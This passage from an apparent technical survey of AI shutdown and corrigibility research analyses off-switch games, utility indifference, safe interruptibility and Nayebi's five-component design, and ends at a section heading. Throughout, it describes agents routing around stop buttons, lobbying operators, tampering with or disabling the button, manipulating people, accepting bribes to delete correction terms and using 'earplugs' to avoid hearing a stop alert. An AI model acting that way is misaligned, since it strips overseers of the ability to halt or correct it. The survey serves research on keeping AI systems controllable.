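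In the first simulation, an agent learns to cross a gridworld, and lava then appears at three places on its route. The overseer recognises lava but doesn't know the way to the goal, and corrects the agent by picking a safe move at random. Asking and overseeing each carry a penalty of 0.1, and entering lava carries a penalty of 50. Within 2,500 rounds of training, the violation rate fell from about 15% to zero, and the share of steps on which the players intervened fell from about half to 28%.

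The second simulation uses 144 office and household tasks with vague instructions. In one, a user asks an assistant to give smart-lock access to everyone invited to a party, without saying which email is the invitation or when access should end. The reward is about +21 if the assistant asks only at those two points, −32 if it never asks, and about −18 if it always asks. Two copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model, one playing the agent and the other the human, trained on 114 of the tasks. On the other 30, their average reward rose from about −20 to +8.4. The agent asked at 99% of the risky steps and 4% of the safe ones.

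The agent's prompt told it to ask when a task was ambiguous or risky, and it already asked at about 85% of the risky steps when training began. Much of what it learned was when not to ask. No real person took part. Neither simulation tests whether an agent obeys a command to stop, because the human can't interrupt an agent that acts without asking.

### When the human doesn't treat a question as a warning

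Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, puts private information back into this choice between playing and asking. A warehouse robot proposes to grab an item from a high shelf, and its sensors show that a bracket is about to give way. The operator can't see this. She values a safe grasp at 430 and a hazardous one at −840, and she puts the probability of a hazard at 0.3. Her expected value for the grasp is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, so she would approve it if asked.

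Asking lowers the payoff by 100. If the operator doesn't treat the question as a warning, it can't change her decision, so the robot doesn't ask and the shelf collapses. If she knows that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, she stops the robot when it asks. The robot assigns a probability of only 0.5 to her minding a collapse, but when there is a hazard, the expected gain from asking is still 0.5 × 840 − 100 = 320. A question from an assistant that asks about everything doesn't warn the operator of a hazard. Tong concludes that designers should make questions credible, for instance by keeping them rare.

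The failure also depends on the robot being unable to drop its own proposal, a restriction that Garber's game doesn't have. If the robot could switch itself off, it would lose nothing by doing so, and this would be better than going ahead unless an operator who didn't mind a collapse valued the hazardous grasp at more than 840.

Tong also considers repeated rounds, in which the operator can learn from accidents or from the robot's questions. In one version, the operator takes a question into account only from the next round, so the first hazardous grasp goes ahead anyway. In the warehouse, the result of that grasp would be enough to make her intervene afterward. Even the mildest outcome, a normal pick, raises her probability of a hazard from 30% to 46%, above the 34% at which she starts to intervene. Asking in the first round would therefore lose 100 and gain nothing. A delayed warning is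 useful only for hazards that people would be slow to discover from the results.

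## Payments for shutting down, and ways of avoiding the command

An agent that must obey every shutdown command it receives can still escape shutdown by avoiding receiving the command. Carey's hard-coded agent, which shuts down whenever the human orders it to, made a losing game worth playing again. But in that game, the faulty agent had to pass through the button state to reach its supposed reward. Carey then gives the agent a route that bypasses the button state.

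### A route around the button

The new route leads to the same loss of 50 as before, but the human can't order a shutdown on the way. The agent still obeys every command and knows that it does. The faulty agent expects the human to order a shutdown only by accident, but it takes the new route because doing so removes even that small risk without penalty. The human loses 50 in 5% of games, and no human policy gives the game a positive value.

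The override works perfectly in this game, but nobody gets the chance to use it. An agent that expected deliberate commands would have a much stronger incentive to avoid the button. If it thought there was a 50% chance of a command, it would give up to 14 of the 28 it expects from the harmful action in order to avoid the button.

An agent that can rewrite its own code can also avoid the command by deleting the code that makes it obey. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes a program that searches for ways to make paperclips. If the program correctly predicts that its shutdown function will lead to fewer paperclips, it has an incentive to delete the function. The shutdown function conflicts with the goal that the rest of the code pursues, so the obvious fix is to make shutting down part of that goal.

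### A bonus for shutting down

In Carey's version of this game, the designers give the agent a large reward for shutting down, although the human places no value on shutdown. Both the faulty agent and the sound one then shut down, so the human gets 0 with either agent.

A smaller bonus wouldn't help. With the payoffs in Carey's earlier games, the faulty agent expects 28 from carrying on, while the sound agent can never earn more than 2. Any bonus large enough to make the faulty agent shut down is therefore at least fourteen times the most the sound agent could earn by working.

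Paying the bonus only after a command gives the agent a reason to influence whether the command comes. Soares and colleagues prove that an agent will accept some loss to prevent the button press if the payment is low enough, and to cause it if the payment is high enough. For example, suppose normal work is worth 10 and people will press the button with probability 0.2. The agent can either talk them out of pressing or raise the probability to 0.7, but doing either reduces the value of its normal work by 1. It prevents the press if the payment is below 5, encourages it if the payment is above 10.6, and does neither if the payment is in between. If influencing people reduces the value of normal work by only 0.1, that middle range shrinks to between 9.5 and 10.06. So the better an agent is at influencing people, the more exact the payment has to be.

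Holtman found the same pattern in the simulated car factory by varying the reward for an electric car after the button press. The agent lobbied to delay the press when the reward was 1.5 or less, and to bring it forward when the reward was 2.5 or more. It did not lobby when the reward was exactly 2, the same as for a petrol car before the press. Designers would have to find that balance before starting the agent, since it would lobby over any reward they planned to set later.

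### Paying exactly what the agent would lose

Under utility indifference, the agent itself calculates the right reward for shutting down. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines an AI rigged with explosives that a person can detonate. An AI that was going to defect would first take control of the detonator. Armstrong keeps the AI's goals the same and changes only how it values the explosion.

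Let $X$ be a chance event that sets off the explosives if $X=1$. For a given history up to that event, let $E_1$ be the possible worlds in which $X=1$ and $E_0$ those in which $X=0$, and let $U(\cdot)$ be the average utility over a set of worlds. In every world with $X=1$, the AI's utility changes from $u$ to

$$v = u - U(E_1) + U(E_0).$$

The average over $E_1$ is now the same as the average over $E_0$, so before the event the AI makes the same decisions however likely the explosion is. It may still defect, but it has no reason to seize the detonator first. Armstrong recommends using something like a quantum measurement for $X$, because if the AI could work out in advance that one outcome was impossible, the formula would require averaging over worlds with zero probability.

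Soares and colleagues apply the idea to the shutdown button. Let $U_N$ be the utility function for normal work and $U_S$ the one for shutting down. If nobody presses the button, the agent gets $U_N$. If somebody does, it gets $U_S$ plus a correction that depends on its earlier action $a$:

$$f(a)=E[U_N\mid \text{not pressed};a]-E[U_S\mid \text{pressed};a].$$

The correction doesn't depend on what the agent does after the press, so the agent then does what $U_S$ rewards, which is to shut down. Beforehand, it expects the same total whether or not the press happens.

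This payment has an advantage over a fixed bonus because it is calculated from the agent's own estimates. If an error in the reward function inflates what the agent expects for continuing, it inflates the payment for stopping by the same amount. Carey's faulty agent expects 28 for continuing and would receive 28 for stopping, while a sound agent that expects 1 would receive 1. The designers therefore don't need to know whether the agent they have built is faulty.

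Carey tests a simple version in which the payment equals the reward the agent expects once it has reached the button state. If going around the button loses the agent a little reward, the agent goes through the button state and the human can shut it down. If going around gains it a little reward, the agent does so, and the human again has no policy with a positive value. Such a gain is quite plausible, since an agent might find another use for the hardware or computing power that the button occupies. Carey also interprets these two games as a choice about whether to remove the parts that carry out a shutdown. Under that interpretation, the payment gives the agent no reason to keep those parts or to build them into its subagents.

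The payment could instead match what the agent would earn by avoiding shutdown, including any gain from the detour. Shutting down then earns the same as the best alternative, so the reward doesn't determine which one the agent picks. Carey considers letting the human break ties, but objects that the agent would then defer in every button state, which defeats the purpose of giving it autonomy.

That objection seems too strong if the human can choose only among the tied options. The agent would stop on request but could still refuse an order to do something it considered worse. A more serious weakness is that the rule has no effect unless the tie is exact, and a small error in either estimate is enough to break the tie.

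### What an indifferent agent neglects

Soares and colleagues show that their agent won't accept any loss, however small, to remain able to shut down. In the earlier example of software for construction machines, suppose that a stop routine lowers the value of the software's normal work from 10 to 9.99. Without the routine, the machines will keep running after a button press, which has a value of −1,000 under $U_S$ instead of 0.

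| | Value if not pressed | $U_S$ if pressed | Correction $f$ | Total if pressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With stop routine | 9.99 | 0 | 9.99 | 9.99 |
| Without stop routine | 10 | −1,000 | 1,010 | 10 |

The agent leaves the routine out because doing so gains it 0.01 in normal work. The correction subtracts whatever the agent expects from $U_S$, so a worse expected shutdown makes the correction larger, which cancels the loss.

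The agent also behaves as if nobody will press the button, because it ranks its actions by $E[U_N\mid\text{not pressed};a]$. This explains the tiny arm mentioned earlier, which presses the button when a coin lands tails. If heads is worth 10 and tails 0, the expected value without the arm is 5. With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the expected value given no press is 10. The correction then gives the agent 10 for tails as well. An agent like this could take wild gambles and arrange its own shutdown whenever it lost.

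A later variant called causal indifference removes both faults. Carey and Everitt describe it as maximising

$$E[R_N\mid \mathrm{do}(\text{no command})]+E[R_S\mid \mathrm{do}(\text{command})],$$

where $R_N$ and $R_S$ are the rewards for normal work and for shutdown. The agent plans for both cases but treats the command as something set from outside. Fixing the button as unpressed doesn't change the coin, so the arm no longer helps. The stop routine is now worth including, since leaving it out gains 0.01 in one term and loses 1,000 in the other. Arbital reports a suspicion that such an agent might still misbehave, because cutting the link between the command and its causes could lead it to give the actual world a very low probability.

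Neither kind of indifference gives the agent a reason to keep people well informed. In an example from Carey and Everitt, an agent earns a little extra by manipulating its operator, who may then fail to ask for a shutdown they would have wanted. Both kinds of agent manipulate the operator and obey whatever command follows. The operator gets −0.25 on average, which is worse than shutting the agent down. The agent gains nothing by preventing the command or by protecting it, so any unrelated gain is enough to determine whether it manipulates the operator.

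### Holtman's factory

Holtman adapts the payment to an agent that acts over many steps. At the moment of the press, the agent receives

$$f_c=V_N-V_S,$$

where $V_N$ is what it could have earned from then on without a press, and $V_S$ is what an agent that properly pursued the post-press reward could earn from the same position. With 20 per step from petrol cars before the press and 10 from electric cars after it, a factory that ran forever with $\gamma=0.9$ would have a $V_N$ of 200 and a $V_S$ of 100. The agent would receive 100 at the press and earn another 100 from electric cars, which adds up to the 200 it would have had anyway.

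With this correction, the agent no longer lobbied. At every level of lobbying power compared, it made petrol cars until people pressed the button and electric cars afterwards.

The simulator also reproduced the weakness that Carey found. Holtman let the agent press or disable the button itself, and varied how this tampering affected production in that step. The agent left the button alone if tampering reduced production by 1%, and tampered if doing so raised production by 1%. With no side effect, it was indifferent between pressing the button, disabling it and leaving it alone. Holtman proposes building the button so that tampering takes substantial resources, which the agent would rather spend on making cars.

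Holtman disputes part of the finding that indifferent agents don't preserve their shutdown behaviour. Soares and colleagues place the utility function outside the world, where nothing can alter it, but Holtman places the reward function inside the world, where the agent could change it, and proves that the agent has an incentive not to. Suppose the agent rewrote the reward that applies after the button press to favour petrol cars. It would then keep making them after the press, which its current reward function scores at −20 per step, or −200 in all. The payment would still be 100, because $V_S$ assumes an agent with the original reward, so the total would be −100 instead of 200.

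This protects the agent's goals but not the tools it uses to pursue them. If the agent lost the ability to make electric cars, the best it could do after the press would be to make nothing, so $V_S$ would fall to 0 and the payment would rise to 200. The agent would lose nothing overall. In one simulation, a process was going to destroy the electric production line at step 10. The agent could have prevented this by making one fewer car at step 3, but it didn't. After the press it made electric cars for three steps and then stood idle.

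Holtman adds a penalty of 10,000 for any step that leaves the agent unable to earn a minimum amount after the button is pressed. With this penalty, the agent saved the electric line. It also built a second assembly line that could be stopped, whereas before it had been indifferent between that and an unstoppable line that took the same resources to build. But the penalty covers only what the reward after a press measures, so it does not apply to a subagent that makes petrol engines rather than whole cars. For such cases, Holtman relies on the expectation that advanced agents will prefer subagents they can redirect. This assumption about efficiency is plausible when plans often change, but it is not part of the proof.

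A large enough bribe can also overcome the agent's incentive to preserve its reward function. In another simulation the agent refused a bribe of four petrol cars to delete its correction term, but accepted six and went back to lobbying. A penalty of 10,000 for changing the reward function raised the bribe needed to about 5,000 cars. Holtman warns that a very large penalty makes extortion easier, because the agent will then give in to even an unconvincing threat to its reward function.

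Indifference also wastes some effort. In one run the agent knew exactly when the press would come, but it acted as if the press would never happen and spent the last step beforehand building a faster petrol line, which it never used.

### Interruptions that don't affect learning

Holtman's simulated agent knows its world perfectly from the start. A learning agent can come to avoid interruptions without planning to, because they lower the rewards it experiences. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong describe a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Whenever it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. A trip outside therefore yields 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors.

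Their solution is to interrupt the agent by temporarily replacing its choice of action. The robot walks inside under a substitute policy, and its records show that it took the action "go inside". If a person carried the robot inside instead, it would look as though trips outside often fail, and any learner would take that into account.

Whether the agent then ignores the interruptions depends on how it learns. Q-learning keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the value of each action in each state. After receiving a reward $r$ and reaching state $s'$, it updates the estimate with a learning rate $\alpha$:

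$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\big].$$

Because it uses the maximum, Q-learning updates its estimates as if the agent will take the best action next, whatever it actually does. This makes Q-learning "off-policy", meaning that it can learn the value of one policy while following another. If an interruption forces a bad action in $s'$, the agent learns that the action is bad, but it doesn't lower its estimate of $s'$ itself. Another common algorithm, Sarsa, replaces the maximum with the value of the action the agent really takes next, so frequent interruptions lower a state's estimated value.

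Orseau and Armstrong illustrate the difference with two states and $\gamma=0.5$. The agent can stay in its starting state for 0.9 per step, or earn 1 per step by moving to a second state, where people sometimes force it to take an action worth 0. Without interruptions, moving is worth 2 and staying is worth 1.8, but if people interrupt at least half the time, moving is worth less than 1.75. Sarsa then learns to stay in the starting state, where nobody interrupts it, while Q-learning still moves. Sarsa needs only a small change to correct this. When an interruption forces an action, the update instead uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy.

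The proof assumes that the agent sees the full state, that there are finitely many states, and that every state is reachable from every other. A permanent off state violates the last condition, so the theorem covers pauses rather than final shutdown. The agent must also keep trying every action, so it has to ignore some interruptions. In one schedule that meets the requirements, the probability of obeying a press at step $t$ can be as low as $1-1/\log t$. After a million steps, an agent obeying at this rate would still ignore about 7% of presses. A designer can replace the 1 in the numerator with a smaller constant, but the agent then explores less where people interrupt it.

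Hidden information can undermine the result even for Q-learning. Suppose a robot's camera can't distinguish a dry ramp from an icy one, and the two are equally likely. Crossing is worth +1 on a dry ramp and −5 on an icy one, or −2 on average. If people stop the robot on 90% of the icy occasions, it makes ten dry crossings for every icy one and estimates the value of crossing at (10 − 5)/11, or about +0.45. The robot hasn't learned to avoid people, but it will cross when nobody is there to stop it, because the interruptions kept most of the icy crossings out of its experience.

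Orseau and Armstrong extend safe interruptibility to an ideal agent that can learn any deterministic computable environment, though no computer could run such an agent. They leave open whether safe interruptibility also extends to policy-search methods, which adjust a policy directly. This is a large gap, because developers commonly train language models with such methods.

Arbital argues that Q-learning is interruptible because it cannot represent the possibility that something will override its next action. An agent that understood how being switched off affects its goals could represent this. The objection doesn't invalidate the theorem, but it limits what the theorem implies about more capable agents, which may predict an interruption before they have experienced one.

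### Commands the agent arranges not to hear

An agent with such a model of the world could learn to obey a command perfectly and still avoid receiving it later. A proposed experiment, which nobody appears to have run, would test for this in a gridworld. An agent that plans with a learned model, such as DeepMind's MuZero, first learns how its world works, including that earplugs block all sound. It then trains to reach goals while an alert sounds at random times, and loses reward for doing anything but standing still during the alert. It has no earplugs in this phase, so it can only learn to stop. Finally, the experimenters give it a new goal and earplugs.

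The agent is expected to put in the earplugs on its first step and then walk to the goal. Suppose the goal is worth 10 and is five steps away, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and an alert would delay the agent by five steps. Walking straight there is worth 5.90 without an alert and 3.49 with one. Putting in the earplugs takes one step and makes the trip worth 5.31 either way, so the agent does better with them if the probability of an alert is above about 24%. If the alert meant permanent shutdown, the threshold would be 10%.

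A control condition without a goal would help show whether the agent uses earplugs to protect its progress or for some other reason. A negative result would be harder to interpret, because the agent has never pursued a goal with earplugs available. It might fail to connect what it knows about earplugs with what it wants, and a more capable agent might succeed.

The prediction also depends on what triggers the penalty. In the proposed design, the agent loses reward only if it moves while it *hears* the alert, so it avoids the penalty if it can't hear. If it lost reward for moving while the alert was *sounding*, wearing earplugs would lead to penalties it couldn't anticipate. In the example, a penalty of about 1.8 or more per alert would make it better to keep listening, however likely the alert was. Designers can easily apply the penalty this way in a simulator, where the program tracks whether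 the alert is on. It is harder to ensure that the agent learns to care about the alert itself rather than the sound, because the two always occur together during training.

Utility indifference has the same problem if the payment depends on what the agent observes. The agent is then indifferent between receiving the command and missing it, so it would avoid the command, for example by wearing earplugs, for any small unrelated benefit.

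Holtman suggests a stop button that works by withholding permission to continue. An operations centre keeps sending the agent this permission, signed with a secret key, until people want to shut it down. Blocking the channel would then stop the agent instead of keeping it running. A broken connection would also stop it, which could be dangerous for a system that is hard to halt safely. To stay on against people's wishes, the agent would have to steal the key or break the encryption, and under Holtman's payment it would not gain enough from staying on to justify the effort.

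## Giving obedience more weight than the task

Under utility indifference, an agent expects the same total reward whether or not it shuts down, so even a small unrelated gain can lead it to avoid the command. A designer could instead make obedience worth more than anything the agent could gain from its task. The reward needed for this depends on what the task can offer and how long the agent expects to keep working.

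### When a finite bonus is not enough

Benavoli and colleagues study a robot that receives an instruction to shut down or stay on, and then chooses both whether to be off and how to carry out a task. They assume that the human's preferences about shutdown and about the task don't depend on each other, which makes the robot's utility a sum of two terms. They prove that the robot can comply with both instructions, whatever the task, only if the shutdown term changes with the instruction. A fixed preference for being on makes it block shutdowns, and a fixed preference for being off makes it cause them. One utility that works is

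$$K\cdot[\text{the robot follows the instruction}]+\nu(x),$$

where the bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise, $\nu(x)$ is the value of doing the task in way $x$, and $K$ is a bonus larger than any possible difference in task value.

If a task is worth between 0 and 10, a bonus of 11 for obeying is enough. A robot with three such tasks ahead of it could gain up to 30 by disobeying, so it needs a bonus above 30. If there is no limit on the number of tasks, no finite bonus is always enough. An infinite bonus doesn't work either, because the robot can't compare ∞ + 3 with ∞ + 7 and so can't tell a good way of doing the task from a bad one.

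Benavoli and colleagues propose a lexicographic utility, which ranks options the way a dictionary orders words. Each option has a pair of scores, the first for obedience and the second for the task, and the task score only breaks ties. The pair (1, 0) ranks above (0, 1,000,000) because no number of completed tasks can outweigh one act of disobedience, while (1, 7) ranks above (1, 3) because their obedience scores are equal.

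The argument against finite bonuses requires total task value that can grow without limit. Discounting prevents this when the value per step is capped. If tasks are worth at most 10 per step, their total discounted value is at most 100 with $\gamma=0.9$, so any bonus above 100 is enough. With $\gamma=0.99$, the bonus must exceed 1,000. The argument therefore applies to agents that give all future tasks full weight, or whose tasks have no maximum value.

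A strict order also causes trouble when outcomes are uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues describe a robot whose highest rule is not to kill. Driving always carries some risk of a fatal accident, so the robot may refuse to drive out for coffee. They expect a shutdown rule to be easier to handle, because the instruction is clear and designers can prepare for the consequences, for instance by having a qualified pilot ready to take over from an autopilot. But an agent can rarely be certain that it will shut down successfully. If a day of testing its stop circuit would raise the probability of success by one in a million, an agent with a strict order would spend the day on tests, and the next day too if more tests would help, while an agent with a bonus of 1,000 would give up at most 0.001 in task reward for the same improvement.

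Benavoli and colleagues also warn against learning the obedience term from people's choices. If the data don't record whether the human had asked for a shutdown, the robot learns a fixed preference for being on or off, depending on which people chose more often. They recommend building in the priority of obedience and learning only the value of tasks, but leave open how to implement this.

### Nayebi's five components

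To get around the impossibility result described earlier, Nayebi proposes rating each outcome by a weighted sum of five scores, $U_1$ to $U_5$, with finite weights $\alpha_1>\alpha_2>\alpha_3>\alpha_4>\alpha_5>0$. The setting is Garber's partially observable off-switch game, except that the assistant can also send the human a message.

| Component | Score | Example weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting unasked or switching itself off | 10 |
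| Switch access | minus the change in the probability that the off switch works | 7 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if every statement is true, −1 otherwise | 6 |
| Low impact | minus the average change in a set of other quantities, from 0 to −1 | 5 |
| Task | the ordinary payoff, from $-B$ to $B$ | 1 |

The weights must also satisfy three inequalities, which Nayebi calls weight gaps. If $c$ is the size of the smallest nonzero impact penalty, they are

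$$\alpha_1>\alpha_3+\tfrac12\alpha_4+B\alpha_5,\qquad \alpha_3>\tfrac12\alpha_4+B\alpha_5,\qquad \alpha_4>\frac{2B}{c}\,\alpha_5.$$

With $B=1$ and $c=0.5$, the right-hand sides for the example weights are 9.5, 3.5 and 4, so all three inequalities hold. If $c$ were 0.01, $\alpha_4$ would have to exceed 200, and the three weights above it would have to be even larger. A February 2026 workshop version of Nayebi's paper suggests rounding impact penalties up to a fixed step so that none can be tiny.

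### Why waiting always beats acting

The main step of Nayebi's Theorem 1 compares the worst result of waiting with the best result of not waiting. At worst, an assistant that waits also lies, has the greatest possible impact and gets the lowest task payoff. Its total is at least

$$\alpha_1-\alpha_3-\alpha_4-B\alpha_5,$$

which is −2 with the example weights. At best, an assistant that acts unasked or switches itself off is truthful, has no impact and gets the highest task payoff. Its total is at most

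$$-\alpha_1+\alpha_3+B\alpha_5,$$

or −3. The difference is $\Delta_1=2\alpha_1-2\alpha_3-\alpha_4-2B\alpha_5$, and the first weight gap makes this positive. Any policy that sometimes fails to wait would therefore score higher by waiting in those cases. Similar comparisons show that the assistant gains by replacing a lie with a true statement or silence, and a high-impact message with one that has no impact.

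The comparison doesn't depend on what the assistant believes, how much the human knows or how often the human makes mistakes, so Garber's finding that a better-informed human can get less deference no longer applies. An assistant with Carey's sign error would also wait if $B$ covers the faulty function's values, which go up to 54.

The theorem proves less about obedience itself, because the rules of the game switch the assistant off if the human refuses, much as programmers hard-coded Carey's agent to obey. The proof also assumes that waiting leaves the switch intact, so it never uses the weight on switch access. The theorem shows that the assistant won't bypass the human in a game where the only way to do so is to act without asking.

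Developers would have to train a model to estimate these components. Nayebi suggests measuring deference in a language model by the probability it gives to stopping, and truthfulness by checking its statements against retrieved documents. Theorem 2 allows for errors. Suppose that the learned total is never wrong by more than $\varepsilon_m$ and the assistant's policy is within $\varepsilon_c$ of the best one. The probability that the assistant fails to wait, lies or has an avoidable impact is then at most

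$$(\varepsilon_c+4\varepsilon_m)\left(\frac1{\Delta_1}+\frac1{\Delta_2}+\frac1{\Delta_3}\right),$$

where $\Delta_2=2\alpha_3-\alpha_4-2B\alpha_5$ is the margin for truthfulness and $\Delta_3=c\,\alpha_4-2B\alpha_5$ the margin for low impact. In the example the three margins are 1, 5 and 0.5, so a combined error of 0.01 allows a failure probability of at most 3.2%.

Nayebi's abstract describes the learning error as a mean-squared error, but the theorem requires a limit on the largest error. An error of 5 in one case out of 10,000 gives a mean-squared error of 0.0025 if the other cases have no error. Shutdown commands are rare, so a model could have a low average error and still make large errors when scoring them.

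### What the assistant gives up

An assistant with these weights asks for approval before every action. If a job took 1,000 steps and each approval took 30 seconds, a person would spend more than eight hours on approvals. Carey and Everitt also warn that constant supervision may be impractical. People who approve a thousand requests in a row are unlikely to examine each one, so a question would no longer alert them to a hazard, which was Tong's concern.

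An assistant that always waits can make up for the lost payoff by sending messages, as it does in the File Deletion Game when it reports which code it has. But it chooses those messages to raise the task score. If the task component contains a sign error, the assistant still waits, but it picks the true statements most likely to win approval for a harmful action. The workshop version relies on the low-impact component to block true but misleading statements, which works only if that component measures the damage the action would do.

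Low impact also carries more weight than the task. With the example weights, an approved action with an impact of 0.5 loses 2.5, while the task payoff can vary by only 2. If one of the measured quantities is whether files are recoverable, an assistant asked to delete files would prefer the human not to approve the deletion. The workshop version proposes quantities that most ordinary work wouldn't affect: whether something could switch the assistant off on the next step, and whether its components and weights are unchanged.

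### From one round to many

Theorem 3 extends the result to a series of rounds with discount factor $\gamma$. If an assistant that was going to act unasked waits instead, it gains at least $\Delta_1$ in that round, but everything afterwards may go differently. No round's total can be larger in size than $B_{\max}=\alpha_1+\alpha_2+\alpha_3+\alpha_4+B\alpha_5$, so later rounds could lose as much as

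$$\varepsilon_0=\frac{2B_{\max}\,\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

The theorem therefore assumes that $\Delta_1$, $\Delta_2$ and $\Delta_3$ are all greater than $\varepsilon_0$.

Raising $\alpha_1$ increases $\Delta_1$, but it also increases $B_{\max}$. Once $\gamma$ reaches 1/2, $\varepsilon_0$ grows at least as fast as $\Delta_1$, and Nayebi concedes that a larger $\alpha_1$ can no longer satisfy the condition. According to the proof, all three margins can hold at once for $\gamma$ below 1/3 in the most favourable case, $c=1$. But this overlooks the order of the weights, because a designer who raises $\alpha_4$ must keep three other weights above it, and all of them add to $B_{\max}$.

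The true limit follows from three facts:

- $\Delta_3$ is less than $\alpha_4$, so $\varepsilon_0$ must be less than $\alpha_4$.
- $\Delta_1>\varepsilon_0$ requires $\alpha_1>\alpha_3+\tfrac12\alpha_4+\tfrac12\varepsilon_0$.
- $\alpha_2$ and $\alpha_3$ are both greater than $\alpha_4$.

Together they give

$$B_{\max}>\alpha_1+\alpha_2+\alpha_3+\alpha_4>4.5\,\alpha_4+0.5\,\varepsilon_0>5\,\varepsilon_0=\frac{10\,B_{\max}\,\gamma}{1-\gamma},$$

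so $\gamma$ must be below 1/11, or about 0.09. An agent with that discount factor plans as if it expected its run to last 1.1 steps. The example weights require a $\gamma$ below 0.009, because $B_{\max}$ is 29 and the smallest margin is 0.5.

Reinforcement learning commonly uses a discount factor $\gamma$ of about 0.99, and developers often train language models with no discounting. At $\gamma = 0.99$, $\varepsilon_0$ is 198 times $B_{\max}$, but no margin can exceed $2B_{\max}$. Nayebi suggests clipping rewards (capping their size) when $\gamma$ is too high. But if every round's total lies between $-M$ and $M$, waiting can gain at most $2M$ in one round, and the possible later loss is still $2M\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. Whatever the cap, that loss is at least as large as the maximum gain when $\gamma$ is 1/2 or more.

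The theorem's bound on failure is also weak when its conditions hold. It multiplies the learning and planning errors by $1+\gamma^{-1}+\gamma^{-2}+\dots$, with one term per round. With $\gamma=0.05$, this factor is 421 for three rounds and more than 500 billion for ten. An agent that discounts so heavily loses almost no discounted reward if it breaks a rule in a later round.

These limits come from the proof, and the design itself may work at higher discount factors. Suppose the assistant can always wait, tell the truth and avoid impact, and the first four components continue to give their maximum after a shutdown. Then an assistant that complies in every round gets the highest possible score on everything except the task. Breaking a rule could improve the task total by at most $2B\alpha_5/(1-\gamma)$, so complying is best if $c\,\alpha_4$ is larger than that. With $B=1$, $c=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.99$,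 this condition holds when $\alpha_4$ is more than 400 times $\alpha_5$, which a designer could arrange.

The assistant needs to earn the same deference reward when it is off as when it waits, or the reward for asking permission becomes a reason to avoid shutdown. In Nayebi's definition, the deference score is 0 for anything other than waiting, acting or switching off, which suggests that an assistant earns no deference reward once it is off. Under the example weights, it earns 10 in every round in which it waits. Suppose it expects the human to answer its next question by shutting it down, but doesn't expect a shutdown in later rounds. Acting unasked then lowers its deference reward by 20 in this round but, with $\gamma=0.9$, preserves 90 from later ones.

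The condition on successors holds in Theorem 3 because the model requires every new agent to inherit the same components and weights. Nayebi proves that if an attacker can change them, no program can determine for every agent whether it will ever break the rules. The proof constructs an agent that breaks the rules if and only if a given computer program halts, and no general method can predict whether a program will halt. Checking an agent over a fixed number of steps is feasible by running many simulations. But Nayebi's proposed test passes any agent whose estimated violation rate is below one in four, so it could miss rare but serious violations.

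### When obedience benefits the human

An obedient agent can still do harm if people give it the wrong instructions, so the algorithm by Carey and Everitt described earlier has two constraints besides obedience. Vigilance requires the human to ask for shutdown whenever continuing looks worse than shutting down, given the information they have. Caution requires shutting down to be worth at least the neutral baseline of 0 on average. An agent that meets all three conditions is "shutdown instructable".

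These conditions guarantee that the human doesn't lose on average. Consider each thing the human might know when deciding. If carrying on looks worse than shutting down, a vigilant human gives the command and an obedient agent stops, so the human gets the value of shutdown. Otherwise, carrying on is worth at least as much as shutdown. Averaging over all the cases gives

$$E[U]\;\ge\;E[U_{S=0}]\;\ge\;0,$$

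where $U_{S=0}$ is the human's utility if the system shuts down. For example, suppose carrying on is worth +4 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, the human can tell which, and shutdown is worth 0. An agent that never stopped would be worth −1.6 on average, and a shutdown-instructable one is worth 2.4.

Caution rules out an agent that makes itself indispensable. If an agent took over a hospital's systems so that switching it off would be worth −20 and leaving it on −5, a vigilant human would leave it on and still be worse off than without the agent. The conditions still allow some manipulation. Carey and Everitt describe an agent that cures cancer but also manipulates people into giving it more computing power. A vigilant human might still prefer this agent to shutting it down.

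An agent that decides for itself when to shut down can also be beneficial, but it protects people less if their values change. In one of Carey and Everitt's examples, a chatbot manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what the user asks, yet shuts down at the right times. If the user came to care only about whether the chatbot obeys, its behaviour would be worth −1 to them, compared with 0 for shutting it down. Carey and Everitt prove that obedience in the agent and vigilance in the people using it are necessary and sufficient to ensure that those people do at least as well as they would by shutting it down, after any change in their values and behaviour that leaves them vigilant.

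Nayebi uses the guarantee to argue that the five components benefit the human, but has to assume vigilance and caution separately. Two small examples in Nayebi's Proposition 2 show why corrigibility alone isn't enough, and why benefit doesn't require it:

- An action is worth −2, being off is worth −1, and the human approves everything. An assistant that always waits and tells the truth is corrigible, but the human gets −2.
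- An action always has a small positive value, and being off is worth 0. An assistant that disables the switch and acts is beneficial but not corrigible.

In the case with the careless human, vigilance alone would raise the result only to −1, because the off state is itself harmful.

Theorem 3 also guarantees a net benefit over many rounds when the components contain errors, but its condition permits no errors. It requires $g\ge B$, where $g$ is the lowest expected task payoff in any history without a failure. No payoff exceeds $B$, so $g$ must equal $B$, and every such history must give the highest possible payoff. The permitted error is proportional to $g-B$, so it is zero.

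The condition is this strict because the proof allows that being off could be worth $B$ in every round. If it is worth 0 instead, and the assistant earns an average of $g$ per round when it doesn't fail, the human benefits as long as the probability of failure is below $g/(B+g)$. If $g$ is a fifth of the maximum payoff $B$, this threshold is one in six. Even then, a designer would need a better bound on the probability of failure than the one in Theorem 3.

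As of December 2026, there appears to be no published reply to Nayebi's theorems and no experimental test of the five components. In the workshop version, Nayebi writes that the results are not a "turn-key solution" for current language models and that the next step is learning the components. About three months after Nayebi's first version, Hudson wrote that no goals in the existing literature were both corrigible and competitive with the alternatives. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) finds that engineers have made real progress on systems that resist interruption but still lack a robust solution.

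## Rewards under which avoiding shutdown gains nothing

Nayebi weights obedience above the task, so the weight on obedience has to grow with the reward the task could offer. Two other designs avoid this by changing which outcomes the agent compares. In Hudson's design, the agent scores every action as if it were going to refuse all commands, so the prospect of a command doesn't affect the scores. In a design by Elliott Thornley, the agent has no preference between a short run and a long one.

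### Scoring actions as if the agent would refuse

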